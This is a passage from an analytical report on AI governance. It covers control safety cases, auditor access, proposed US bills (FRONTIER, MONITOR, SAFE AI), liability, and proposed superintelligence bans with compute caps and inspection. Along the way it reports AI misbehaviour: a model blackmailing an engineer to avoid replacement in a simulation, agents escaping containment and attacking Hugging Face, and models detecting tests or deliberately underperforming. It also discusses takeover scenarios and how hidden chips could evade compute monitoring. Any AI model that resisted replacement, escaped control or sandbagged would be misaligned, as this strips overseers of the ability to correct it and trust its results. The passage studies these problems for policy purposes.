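The arithmetic is correct, but a competent reviewer would reject this draft for two reasons, either of which makes the one-in-a-thousand figure meaningless. The model may have recognised during the trial year that it controlled nothing, so it may behave differently with real switches. The testers also chose commands at random, whereas a model trying to cause a blackout would look for the one command that the device misses.

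The company could respond by proving mathematically that the device blocks every command that would overload a line. It would then no longer need to know how often the model sends dangerous commands, or why. The reviewer would still need to ask whether the model could reach the switches by some other route, and whether the proof covers every way of causing a blackout or only overloaded lines. Engineers can investigate both questions without interpreting the model's internal workings.

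The revised draft is what researchers call a control safety case, which argues that a system is safe enough even if the model is misaligned. Seth and Sankarapu accept that such arguments are useful but note that controls limit the risk only as long as they work. They cite a study in which procedures for escalating problems greatly reduced how often models attempted blackmail in a simulated company, but stress that the underlying tendency remained. That tendency matters a great deal if the controls might fail. Still, an official who cannot verify a model's aims does better to ask for an argument that does not depend on them.

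### When the developer writes the case

One of OpenAI's safety cases failed in September, when an agent escaped containment. The written case had identified the assumptions that an outside reviewer could have tested beforehand. OpenAI's November policy already treats research, internal deployment and external deployment separately. A regulator could reasonably ask for a new safety case at each stage, because a model used by a company's own staff can reach different systems from one in a sealed test.

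In its published risk reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to misbehave in high-stakes settings. The METR researchers who reviewed that argument had only the company's report, so they could check whether the conclusion followed from the evidence presented, but not whether Anthropic had omitted contrary evidence.

The main objection to safety cases is that the developer chooses the claim, selects the evidence and decides which rebuttals to answer, and it earns money if the reviewer agrees. Developers sometimes publish evidence against their own products. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, for example, described a simulation in which the model threatened to reveal an affair of the engineer responsible for replacing it. But a legislator should not rely on a company to disclose such a result when a major launch depends on the outcome.

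The developer is better placed than the regulator to write the safety case's claim and argument, because it knows far more about the system. A paid independent team should write the rebuttals. That team would need access to the system and to the developer's unpublished results. It should publish the objections it could not resolve, so that the official who approves the system has to accept those risks openly.

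California and New York laws require summaries of assessments and results, but not a safety case. A company can therefore publish its conclusion that a risk is low without the reasoning behind it.

### Claims that auditors cannot check

Seth and Sankarapu argue that existing rules have a deeper problem, which is that they presume evidence that outside evaluators cannot get. They examined 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments, including voluntary company frameworks and the vetoed SB 1047. For each one, they compared the access to a model that its evidence presumes with the access that outside evaluators routinely have. They used a five-step scale:

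1. sending the model prompts and reading its answers;
2. also reading the developer's documentation;
3. seeing some of the model's internal activity;
4. having the full weights, training data and training process;
5. inspecting the model with the legal powers of a state.

They rated an instrument green if evaluators already have enough access, amber if a special arrangement could provide it, and red if the access needed is not in use on any scale. Sixteen instruments are amber, one is split between green and amber, and one has no rating. The three reds are SB 53, SB 1047 and a group of articles in the EU AI Act. One of those articles calls for human overseers to "correctly interpret" a system's output but sets no standard for how accurate an interpretation has to be. A developer could comply by supplying a chart of which words the model attended to, even if the chart did not explain the model's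 decision.

The split rating went to Singapore, whose AI Verify toolkit mainly tests for properties such as bias and robustness to specified inputs. Anyone who can prompt a model can repeat such tests. The researchers think the toolkit does well because its claims don't go beyond what tests can support. But they argue that good behaviour in tests cannot show that a model has no hidden aims.

That argument is sound, but the ratings are less reliable. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that their coding rests partly on their own judgment and that they checked only four of the 21 instruments against the primary texts. They also gave SB 53 and the EU's rules for the largest general-purpose models the same access code, prompts plus documentation, yet rated SB 53 red and the EU rules amber. They report that changing the ratings they consider most open to dispute would not alter the overall result,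 but SB 53's rating is not among those.

Seth and Sankarapu misdescribe SB 53, although it was one of the four texts they checked. They write that the law has no civil penalties, when it allows up to $1 million per violation. More importantly, they treat it as requiring developers to claim that hidden aims are absent, which it does not. A developer could lawfully report that it had looked for hidden aims, found none and could not rule them out. Seth and Sankarapu partly anticipate this objection, noting that many laws deliberately regulate a company's procedures because nobody can verify the outcome. The main problem with California's law is therefore that it accepts very weak evidence, rather than that it demands impossible evidence. A reader may take a published finding of "low risk" to mean that someone has ruled out hidden aims.

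The researchers propose a voluntary trial of stronger evidence. A developer would make a specific claim, such as that its model reliably refuses to help with biological weapons, and support it with the three kinds of internal evidence the researchers want evaluators to have: a probe, activation patching and a before-and-after comparison. An outside evaluator would repeat all three on secure hardware that keeps the weights sealed, and would publish the result whether or not the evidence held up. An independent body would set the pass marks in advance, such as an AUROC of at least 0.95 for the probe.

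The fixed pass marks and compulsory publication would improve on current practice whatever kind of evidence is used. But claims about hidden aims are much harder to check than claims about refusing dangerous requests, and the trial is limited to claims that an evaluator can score on a set of test cases. It would therefore not help to check the hardest claims. The researchers also think the full set of experiments is not yet practical on secure hardware for the largest models, which are the ones these laws cover.

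Seth and Sankarapu's other recommendation, that legal texts state what each kind of evidence can establish, needs no new technology. California could do this by requiring every transparency report to list the dangerous properties that the developer tested for but could not rule out. An official deciding whether to allow a model to be used with a power grid would learn more from that list than from a summary conclusion that the risk was low.

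## Bills for audits, licences and halt orders

Three proposals in the US Congress would let officials keep a frontier model off the market because it is dangerous, which none of the state laws allows. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, all appeared within two weeks in late 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None of the three is law. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again.

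The table also includes the first version of the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July. People often confuse it with Trahan's revision, which differs in important ways.

| Proposal | Who tests | What a model has to meet | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9925 (July) | Private verifiers with a government licence | Expected benefits greater than catastrophic risk | Mostly overridden |
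| Revised FRONTIER Act (November) | Independent verifiers | No binding federal safety standard | Kept |
| MONITOR Act (December) | Independent verifiers | Official approval before release | Kept |
| SAFE AI Act (December draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Safety standards set by the government | Kept |

### What counts as a frontier model and a catastrophe

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same threshold as the three state laws. A cluster of 20,000 chips, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, would take about 58 days to reach that threshold. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by doing more of the training after pre-training.

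Officials could raise this threshold by regulation but could not lower it, which they would need to do if developers keep finding more efficient methods. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year. A model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would need only an eighth of that in three years, so the bill would no longer cover it, although it would be just as dangerous.

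The heavier duties also depend on a developer's revenue and spending. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July bill, a "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. A "very large" one has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Large developers must publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit, and very large ones must also hire a verifier. A developer has to meet both conditions, so a company that spent $20 billion on a model only for its own research, with nothing to sell, would be in neither group. It would still have to report serious incidents, and the government could order it to stop.

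The definition of "catastrophic risk" determines what verifiers look for. Like California's, it covers more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model helps with a weapon, commits an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or evades control. The July bill adds cyber weapons to the list.

This leaves out ordinary mistakes. A model with permission to run a regional power grid might misjudge a storm and cause a blackout that kills 200 people. Because the model would not have helped with a weapon, attacked anyone or evaded control, the bill would probably not treat the risk of such a blackout as catastrophic. A verifier could then approve the developer's safeguards without considering that risk.

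FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the state laws with a June draft, which did not require the harm to come from a single incident. The July bill restored that condition. Under that condition, a model could help thieves steal $1 million from each of 5,000 companies in separate attacks, a total of $5 billion, without any one incident coming near the limit.

The July bill has a better reporting rule than California's law. It would require developers to report any loss of control of a frontier model, whether or not it hurt anyone. The rule would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

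### Verifiers with a government licence

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post on the bill, notes that Obernolte and Trahan turned the draft's core into H.R. 9925 in only seven weeks. Policy Gradients, which generally favours the bill, reports that the draft was heavily criticised for overriding state rules. The July version still barred states from adding duties on auditing, incident reporting and disclosure of catastrophic risks. Trahan dropped that restriction in the revision and released a summary on November 19, according to Targeted News Service. Obernolte is still in talks with Trahan but has not formally joined the new bill.

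Both versions rely on independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that assess developers. The July text explains how the system would work:

1. An organisation applies for a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It has to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit the benchmarks and methods it plans to use.
2. Each very large developer hires a licensed verifier, which can see the company's unredacted records at any time.
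3. The verifier assesses whether the developer's framework, management, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".
4. If it decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary.

The bill defines the acceptable level as one at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. A model can meet this standard even if nobody can confirm that it is aligned, so the bill does not ban all such models. The standard is still a real test if verifiers apply it honestly, but the bill sets no upper limit on the risk they can accept.

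Take a model with expected benefits of $200 billion and a 1% chance of causing a million deaths. At $10 million a life, the expected loss is

0.01 × 1,000,000 × $10 million = $100 billion

The model passes because the benefits are twice as large, but it would have failed if the verifier had put the chance at 3%. Nobody can currently distinguish a 1% chance of such harm from a 3% chance, so a verifier who wanted to please a client could choose the lower figure in good conscience. British nuclear regulators avoid part of this problem by treating risks above a fixed level as unacceptable. Congress could add a similar limit.

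Before licensing a verifier, the Under Secretary must find that every element of its plan is "adequate to ensure" that the models it assesses reach the acceptable level. Read strictly, this requires the Under Secretary to confirm that the verifier's methods work, rather than that a model is safe. If no method can guarantee an accurate judgement of a model's risk, no applicant qualifies, and developers cannot hire the verifiers that the law requires. A regulator would surely read "ensure" more loosely to make the system work, but Congress could avoid the argument by requiring verifiers to publish how often their methods succeed on models with planted secrets.

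Without such a test, a system that hides misbehaviour could well pass. According to the sponsors' summary, verifiers would have access to materials, records and assessments, but the summary does not mention the model's weights or permission to train copies of it. A verifier could therefore examine the company's procedures thoroughly and still learn very little about how the model would behave when nothing indicated that it was being monitored.

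Supporters expect competition and accountability to keep verifiers careful. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which backs the bill, told Capitol Releases that lawmakers cannot write perfect rules for a technology that is hard to measure and changes so fast. Freedman prefers a competitive market of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Under the July bill, a verifier loses its licence if models it verified fall short, unless it had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice.

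That works for failures that happen often. When disasters are rare, a careless verifier can stay in business for years. If it approves five models, each with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, the chance that nothing happens in three years is 0.98<sup>15</sup>, or about 74%. Because developers choose which verifier to hire, it may well have attracted clients during that time by being cheaper and quicker than more careful ones. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report each year on whether verifiers were still independent. Having the regulator assign verifiers to developers would do more to keep them independent.

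### Halt orders and the burden of proof

The July bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and expires after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding. The Secretary normally has to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time. At a hearing, the Secretary has to justify the order. Breaking an order would cost a developer up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

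This would be a considerable improvement on the order to Anthropic in June 2026, which had no established process behind it. The company would know the reasons for the order, the restrictions and what it had to do to get the order lifted. Because the order must set out how it can be lifted, an official can sensibly demand only what a company is able to do. A company can fix a jailbreak or repair a sandbox within 45 days, but it cannot prove that its model has no hidden aims. If an order required that proof, the model would stay off the market for as long as the Secretary kept renewing the order.

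The same evidence can lead to opposite results under a licensing law and a halt-order law. Suppose an official has seen a model pass every test but still thinks there is a 9% chance that it is misaligned. Under a licensing law, the developer has to make the case for release, and the official may reasonably refuse the licence. Under a halt-order law, the official has to make the case for stopping, and will have trouble pointing to anything the model has done wrong. If the confirmation claim is right, this kind of doubt will be common, and who has the burden of proof may matter more than any other choice in the bill.

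The July text defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, which makes the official's task a little easier than the word "imminent" suggests. A model that could give a novice a recipe for a nerve agent arguably presents such a risk now, even if no novice has asked for one. A developer would argue in court that the harm itself has to be close. Congress should settle the question in the text, because the answer determines whether officials can act on dangerous abilities or only on signs of an actual attack.

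Halt orders can also come too late. Nobody can order a halt before learning of the danger, and the 72 hours for a referral start only when the verifier has reached a decision. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did their damage in about three days. Someone inside the company therefore has to stop a dangerous model the first time, though a government order can keep it from running again.

### Approval before release

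Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to another release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system, under which developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. They say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Independent organisations would do the verification.

The value of such a licence depends on what a developer must do to get it. If the developer had to demonstrate that its model was aligned, no current frontier model could qualify, and the law would amount to a ban. If the developer only had to complete a prescribed list of tests, the licence would be a formality for a model that can detect when it is being tested. As a middle option, the regulator could require a safety case for a stated use and decide openly whether to accept the remaining risk. It could then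 approve a model for answering insurance queries but not for operating a power grid.

Opponents of approval before release raise some serious objections, including delay. A hospital cannot use a model to find flaws in its software while the model awaits approval, and criminals may be using a rival model in the meantime. Delay also does less for safety than it seems to. If a company finishes a new model every two months and each review takes four months, its staff could be using two newer models by the time the public gets the first. A licence required only for release would leave the company's most capable models unexamined while its staff used them.

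Licensing can also protect large companies from competition. A $20 million application costs 0.4% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $5 billion a year, but 40% for one that earns $50 million. Tiers like those in H.R. 9925 reduce this problem, but they exempt small developers whose models may be just as dangerous. Officials could also abuse the power to refuse licences, for example by delaying a company that had criticised the government. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make such abuse harder, whereas outsiders have no way to detect it under the White House's unpublished framework.

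The most difficult objection is that regulators do not yet have methods good enough to justify a decision. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a blueprint for federal rules, warns that a rule requiring assessment before release binds only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". If CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, cannot keep up with releases, it will either delay every model or approve them without proper review. The institute also questions the plan to build a private market of assessors from nothing. It suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to cover.

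More staff would speed up reviews, but they would not give examiners a reliable way to find hidden aims. Without one, a regulator would find approvals as hard to justify as refusals, so it should not approve everything. The lack of a reliable method is a good reason to require licences only for uses in which a mistake could be grave, and to base decisions on things an examiner can check, such as whether a separate device blocks dangerous commands.

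Supporters of binding rules are more worried about leaving decisions to companies. On September 16, a coalition including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders. In the letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition asks Congress to empower the government, "not AI companies", to set mandatory safety standards. It also wants compulsory independent audits, closer examination of models before they are deployed internally or externally, and freedom for states to go further. The signatories argue that companies have not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that transparency will keep falling short without binding standards.

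They are right that a company which writes its own rules, as California allows, can make them easy to follow. But the letter does not specify what the government's standards should contain, and a binding standard may still be impossible to meet. Congress could sensibly bind developers to standards for containment, monitoring, outside access and the time it takes to stop a model, because an inspector can check all of these without knowing the model's aims. If a standard simply required models to be safe, officials would have to confirm that they were, which they cannot do.

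Senators were discussing a less specific duty at about the same time. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could request proof that developers were meeting a "duty of care" by taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Any careful company could supply that proof, because it concerns the company's conduct rather than the model's. A developer that used the best available methods and found nothing would not be in breach, even if its model were deceptive. The standard for reasonable steps would become stricter as those methods improved, without a new law, but companies might not learn what it required until they were accused of violating it.

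### Evaluators inside the company

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three proposals. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a release from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, Maloy, the only Republican sponsor, said companies should show "they've done their homework before those systems go into wide use". A company could do that even if nobody can tell from the results whether its model is aligned.

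Testing before internal use covers the period that a licence at release misses. Evaluators who work inside the company could also follow a model through training. They might come to see things as the company does, since they would share its offices and depend on its staff for explanations. Rotating them between companies would reduce this risk.

The draft would also let CAISI make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs they use to develop frontier models, and maintain set levels of human oversight. CAISI would not have to judge any particular model to do this. Hashim and colleagues point out that the provision would in effect let the agency ban fully automated AI research. The provision also partly answers Lorica's objection that nobody can define "recursive self-improvement" well enough to prohibit it, because a regulator could instead specify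 which decisions a person has to make.

Bounds on inputs such as computation would be harder to get around than bounds on capabilities. A model that deliberately underperforms in tests could stay within a limit on measured ability while its real ability grew much faster, but it cannot make a data centre appear to use less electricity. However, a better algorithm can produce a large gain in ability with no extra computation, so a regulator would probably need both kinds of bound. It should also investigate if a company's computing grew quickly while its test scores stayed flat.

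Slower growth gives examiners more time with each model and makes it less likely that a model will be far more capable than its predecessor, on which most of the evidence was gathered. It does not make any individual model safer. If alignment can never be confirmed, the extra time is still useful for building safeguards that do not depend on alignment.

The main weakness of the draft is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If the bill became law in March 2027, developers would not have to comply with most of it until September 2028. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have required frameworks and audits a year after it became law. Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, but it would set few minimum standards during those 18 months. Until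 its standards applied, many of the requirements on developers would have to come from state laws, including the Illinois audits that begin in January 2028.

### Making developers pay for unintended harm

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This provision comes closer than anything else in the three proposals to Arvan's view that only deterrence and correction can produce good behaviour, though it would deter companies rather than models.

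Suppose a company tells an AI agent to test its software, and the agent breaks into a stranger's server to find a shortcut. In an ordinary negligence case, the stranger has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which is difficult when there is no agreed standard of care and the evidence is on the developer's computers. If the SAFE AI Act's final text makes the developer liable whether or not it was careless, the stranger would need to prove only that the agent broke in, that nobody intended it to, and how much damage it caused.

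Such a rule would make misalignment itself costly for the developer, who would pay when its system hurt somebody by doing something nobody intended. Good test results would not exempt the developer, so it would have a reason to look for problems that regulators had not listed. The rule would be less clear in cases of misuse. If a criminal asks a model to steal money and it does, the criminal intended the theft but the developer did not, so the text needs to specify whose intentions count.

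Trahan's separate liability bill, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026) reported in October in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Combined with the revised FRONTIER Act, it would also make verifiers' reports useful in court, because a developer that ignored a verifier's warning would struggle to defend itself. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks liability for severe harms is what would attach consequences to a developer's other obligations, but complains that the blueprint it reviewed stated liability as a single principle without explaining how it would work.

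Liability is a good fit for an insurer whose model wrongly refuses claims, since the victims can identify themselves and money can put most of the harm right. It works badly when the damage is larger than the company can pay. A developer that considers only its own finances will buy a precaution if

cost < reduction in the chance of disaster × the smaller of the damage and the company's assets

Suppose a disaster would cause $1 trillion of damage, the company has assets of $100 billion, and a precaution would make the disaster one percentage point less likely. Society should be willing to spend up to $10 billion on the precaution, but the company will spend at most $1 billion, because it cannot lose more than its assets. If there is also only a 50% chance that investigators could trace the disaster to the company's model, that limit falls to $500 million. A larger disaster would not raise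 either limit, so the company's spending would fall even further short of what society should be willing to spend.

Compulsory insurance would reduce this gap. A law could require anyone who puts a model in control of a power grid to hold enough cover for a regional blackout, and insurers could refuse those with poor safeguards. But insurers have limited funds too, and none could pay for a disaster that killed millions. To set a premium, they would also need to estimate how likely the model was to cause a blackout, with no better evidence about its aims than the official has.

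## Proposals to ban development until safety is shown

Under audits, licences and halt orders, companies can keep building more capable models, and officials deal with each one as it arrives. Some researchers and politicians want to stop development earlier, arguing that nobody should build the most capable systems if their safety cannot be confirmed.

These proposals would usually ban "superintelligence", meaning AI that far outperforms all humans at almost every mental task. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports going ahead. More than 50,000 people signed the statement, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and public figures from both left and right, according to the Center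 for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

The statement does not explain how a prohibition would work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that does. Its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit AI training and research, possibly for decades. An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

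In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence in the United States. It would also pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal department had set rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), though several employees of leading AI companies support it.

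### Failures that allow no second attempt

The argument for a ban has four steps:

1. A superintelligence with the wrong aims could kill everyone or take power permanently, so nobody could correct the mistake and try again.
2. Developers can safely test their methods only on systems too weak to do this.
3. Nobody can know from those tests alone that the methods will still work on a system strong enough to do it.
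4. The people at risk include billions who never agreed to it, so whoever wants to build the system has to show that it is safe.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI defend the first three steps in an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *A Closer Look at Before and After* divides AI development into the time before AI could kill everyone if it preferred to, and the time after. It compares testing an AI in the first period to making a man called Bob mock dictator of a town before deciding whether to make him dictator of the country. Bob may behave well while the townspeople can still beat him up and refuse him the job, so his good conduct is little evidence of what he would do with an army.

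Researchers could try to convince a weak model that it has an army, and then train it not to abuse its power. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this would test only models naive enough to be fooled. Reading a model's internal activity would not solve the problem either. Researchers would need a theory of how that activity changes as the model becomes more capable, and they could not test the theory on a superintelligence beforehand.

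This is a better argument than Arvan's because it does not depend on counting unsafe rules and does not undermine ordinary testing. An insurer whose model wrongly refuses a claim can correct the mistake. Even if a model blacks out a region, engineers will still be alive to restore the power and take the model off the grid. Those uses may need strict rules, but they allow a second attempt.

The argument is weaker if people can control when "after" begins. What an AI system can do depends on its intelligence, what it is connected to, and other people's defences, so a developer could try to keep a very capable model away from anything dangerous. But OpenAI's agents reached the internet twice in 2026 when they were not supposed to. A developer would need much better containment before relying on it to hold a more capable system.

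Whether developers should have to prove safety also depends on how large the risk is. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and that governments take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. But a ban would also lead to deaths if AI would have saved lives. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a third of those deaths, a ten-year ban would lead to 200 million additional deaths, equal to 2.5% of the world's 8 billion people. Counting only people alive today, the ban would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 2.5 percentage points.

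The ban easily passes this test if the chance is 10% and ten years of research would halve it, but it fails if the chance is only 1%, even if it removes the risk entirely. Anyone who also counts future generations should accept a much longer delay. These figures are invented, but they show why people who agree that safety is unconfirmed can still disagree about a ban. The calculation assumes that researchers would make progress during the ban. If they learned nothing, the risk would be just as large when the ban ended.

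### Would the ban ever end?

A ban until safety is shown is permanent if nobody can ever show it. The proposals differ greatly in what would end them.

| Proposal | What it would stop | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and research towards superintelligence | Still open to debate, but possibly a years-long record of solving alignment problems and agreement that the methods work |
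| Sanders and Casar's ban | Building or deploying superintelligence | No end planned |
| Sanders and Casar's pause | Work on systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations | A fully staffed federal department with clear rules |

Sanders and Casar accept a permanent ban on superintelligence, although a later Congress could repeal it. Their pause on other advanced AI could end without anyone showing that those systems were safe. Companies would then need a charter from the department, and whether they had to show safety would depend on the department's conditions for granting one.

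The Statement on Superintelligence requires agreement among scientists that superintelligence will be built safely, which is less than proof. Doctors agree that many drugs are safe enough to prescribe, although nobody has proved it. But if most AI researchers came to believe that no evidence could confirm a superintelligence was safe, they could not honestly agree that developers would build it safely, and the prohibition would stay. A law based on the statement would also have to define whose agreement counts and how broad it must be. The statement also requires public support, which is a different kind of condition because it concerns consent to the risk. People could reasonably reject a superintelligence they believed was safe, for instance because it would put them out of work.

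Scher and colleagues would accept a track record, but it would come from weaker systems, and by their own argument, success with those does not guarantee success with a superintelligence. A theory that correctly predicted, in advance, the behavior of several generations of models, each much more capable than the last, would be more convincing evidence, though the step to superintelligence would still be untested.

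Yudkowsky and Soares concede that engineers with a strong enough theory sometimes succeed at the first attempt, but they doubt that a regulator would recognise when a theory was too weak. They imagine aliens who offer humanity great wealth for making one interstellar delivery, but will destroy humanity if the delivery fails. Scientists relying on Newton's laws could point to centuries of successful predictions, and the only evidence against the laws would be small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. A regulator would need extraordinary courage to refuse, yet the delivery would fail because Newton's laws do not hold near the speed of light. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that humanity should "back off from the problem entirely".

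This conclusion is consistent, but it gives researchers no standard to meet. Legislators who want the ban to be temporary would have to specify what evidence would end it and accept some remaining risk. The impossibility theorems do not rule out such evidence, because researchers might still design a particular system along with a proof about it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the burden of proof on the case for stopping. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes him as writing that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Nobody knows how to prove that safe AI is impossible, either, so a company that waits to be convinced of it may never stop, much as a ban that requires proof of safety may never be lifted.

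### Lost benefits and rivals who continue

Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Supporters of a ban reply that people could keep using existing AI. The draft treaty also makes exceptions for safe, specialised systems, such as self-driving cars. Both measures would preserve many of the benefits, but perhaps not cures that only a much more capable general system could find.

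A ban in one country might also achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, developers in another country might catch up in a couple of years. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

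A country gains nothing by building a superintelligence first if no one could control it. This is a good argument against racing for those who think loss of control is nearly certain. But a government that puts the chance at 10% may see a 90% chance of winning, and may expect its rival to take the same risk. It would then fear that stopping alone would leave the danger in place and let its rival win. An agreement that bound both countries would remove that fear, so the objection about stopping alone is much stronger against a national ban than against a global one.

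Sanders and Casar would start the American pause at once and have the government pursue international agreements in the meantime. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, would also set a condition for ending the pause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. China could keep negotiating while its companies caught up, so the United States would need to decide beforehand how long to wait.

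### Which systems to ban

A criminal law has to define what developers may not build. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar released in early September, covers AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. But the bill's text covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). A model that does most office work as well as an average employee could therefore fall under the summary's wording but not the bill's. Developers would also need to know whether "human performance" means that of an average person or the best expert.

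The bill's other definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, which nobody can safely test for. Roll Call reports that the bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", such as being able to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Testers can look for these, so they are more useful to an official than a rule about a model's aims. But almost any language model can write a convincing lie, so a ban on the ability to deceive could cover today's chatbots. The ban could also miss a model that underperformed in tests.

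Limits on computation avoid both problems because they do not depend on how a model behaves. The draft treaty would prohibit training with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring above 10<sup>22</sup>. These limits are very strict. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, already took about four times as many operations as the higher limit allows.

Like the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, these limits would weaken as methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. After five years, a permitted run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations could achieve as much as a run 243 times larger does today:

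3<sup>5</sup> × 10<sup>24</sup> ≈ 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup>

That is more than twice the threshold in the California, New York and Illinois laws. The treaty would therefore also ban research into more efficient methods for general AI. Its drafters admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep the limits effective. The capability limits in the SAFE AI draft would not need such a ban, but officials would have to trust their measurements of what each model can do.

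### Can inspectors verify a ban?

Inspectors can check a limit on computation without knowing anything about a model's aims. Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and few companies make them. Under the draft treaty, governments would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, informants and inspections, and track new ones from the factory. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's powerful H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors would check whether the owner was running an existing model, which the treaty would allow, or training a new one.

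If each chip performs 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, 16 chips would reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations in about a week, so a small company could secretly carry out a run that required approval. The same chips would take two years to reach the prohibited level of 10<sup>24</sup>. A government that hid 1,600 chips at 100 sites could reach that level in a week if the sites worked together perfectly. Those chips would cost about $50 million at 2025 prices, which is very little for a government. In practice, slow connections between sites would slow the work, and a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take two years even without delays.

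Inspectors therefore have a good chance of noticing a secret project as large as today's biggest training runs, but a poorer chance of noticing smaller ones, which become more dangerous as methods improve. Scher and colleagues believe their plan would have been sufficient if governments had adopted it in late 2025. But they are judging their own plan, and they acknowledge that tools for checking chips remotely are at an early stage. Inspectors would initially need continuing physical access, which could expose commercial and military secrets.

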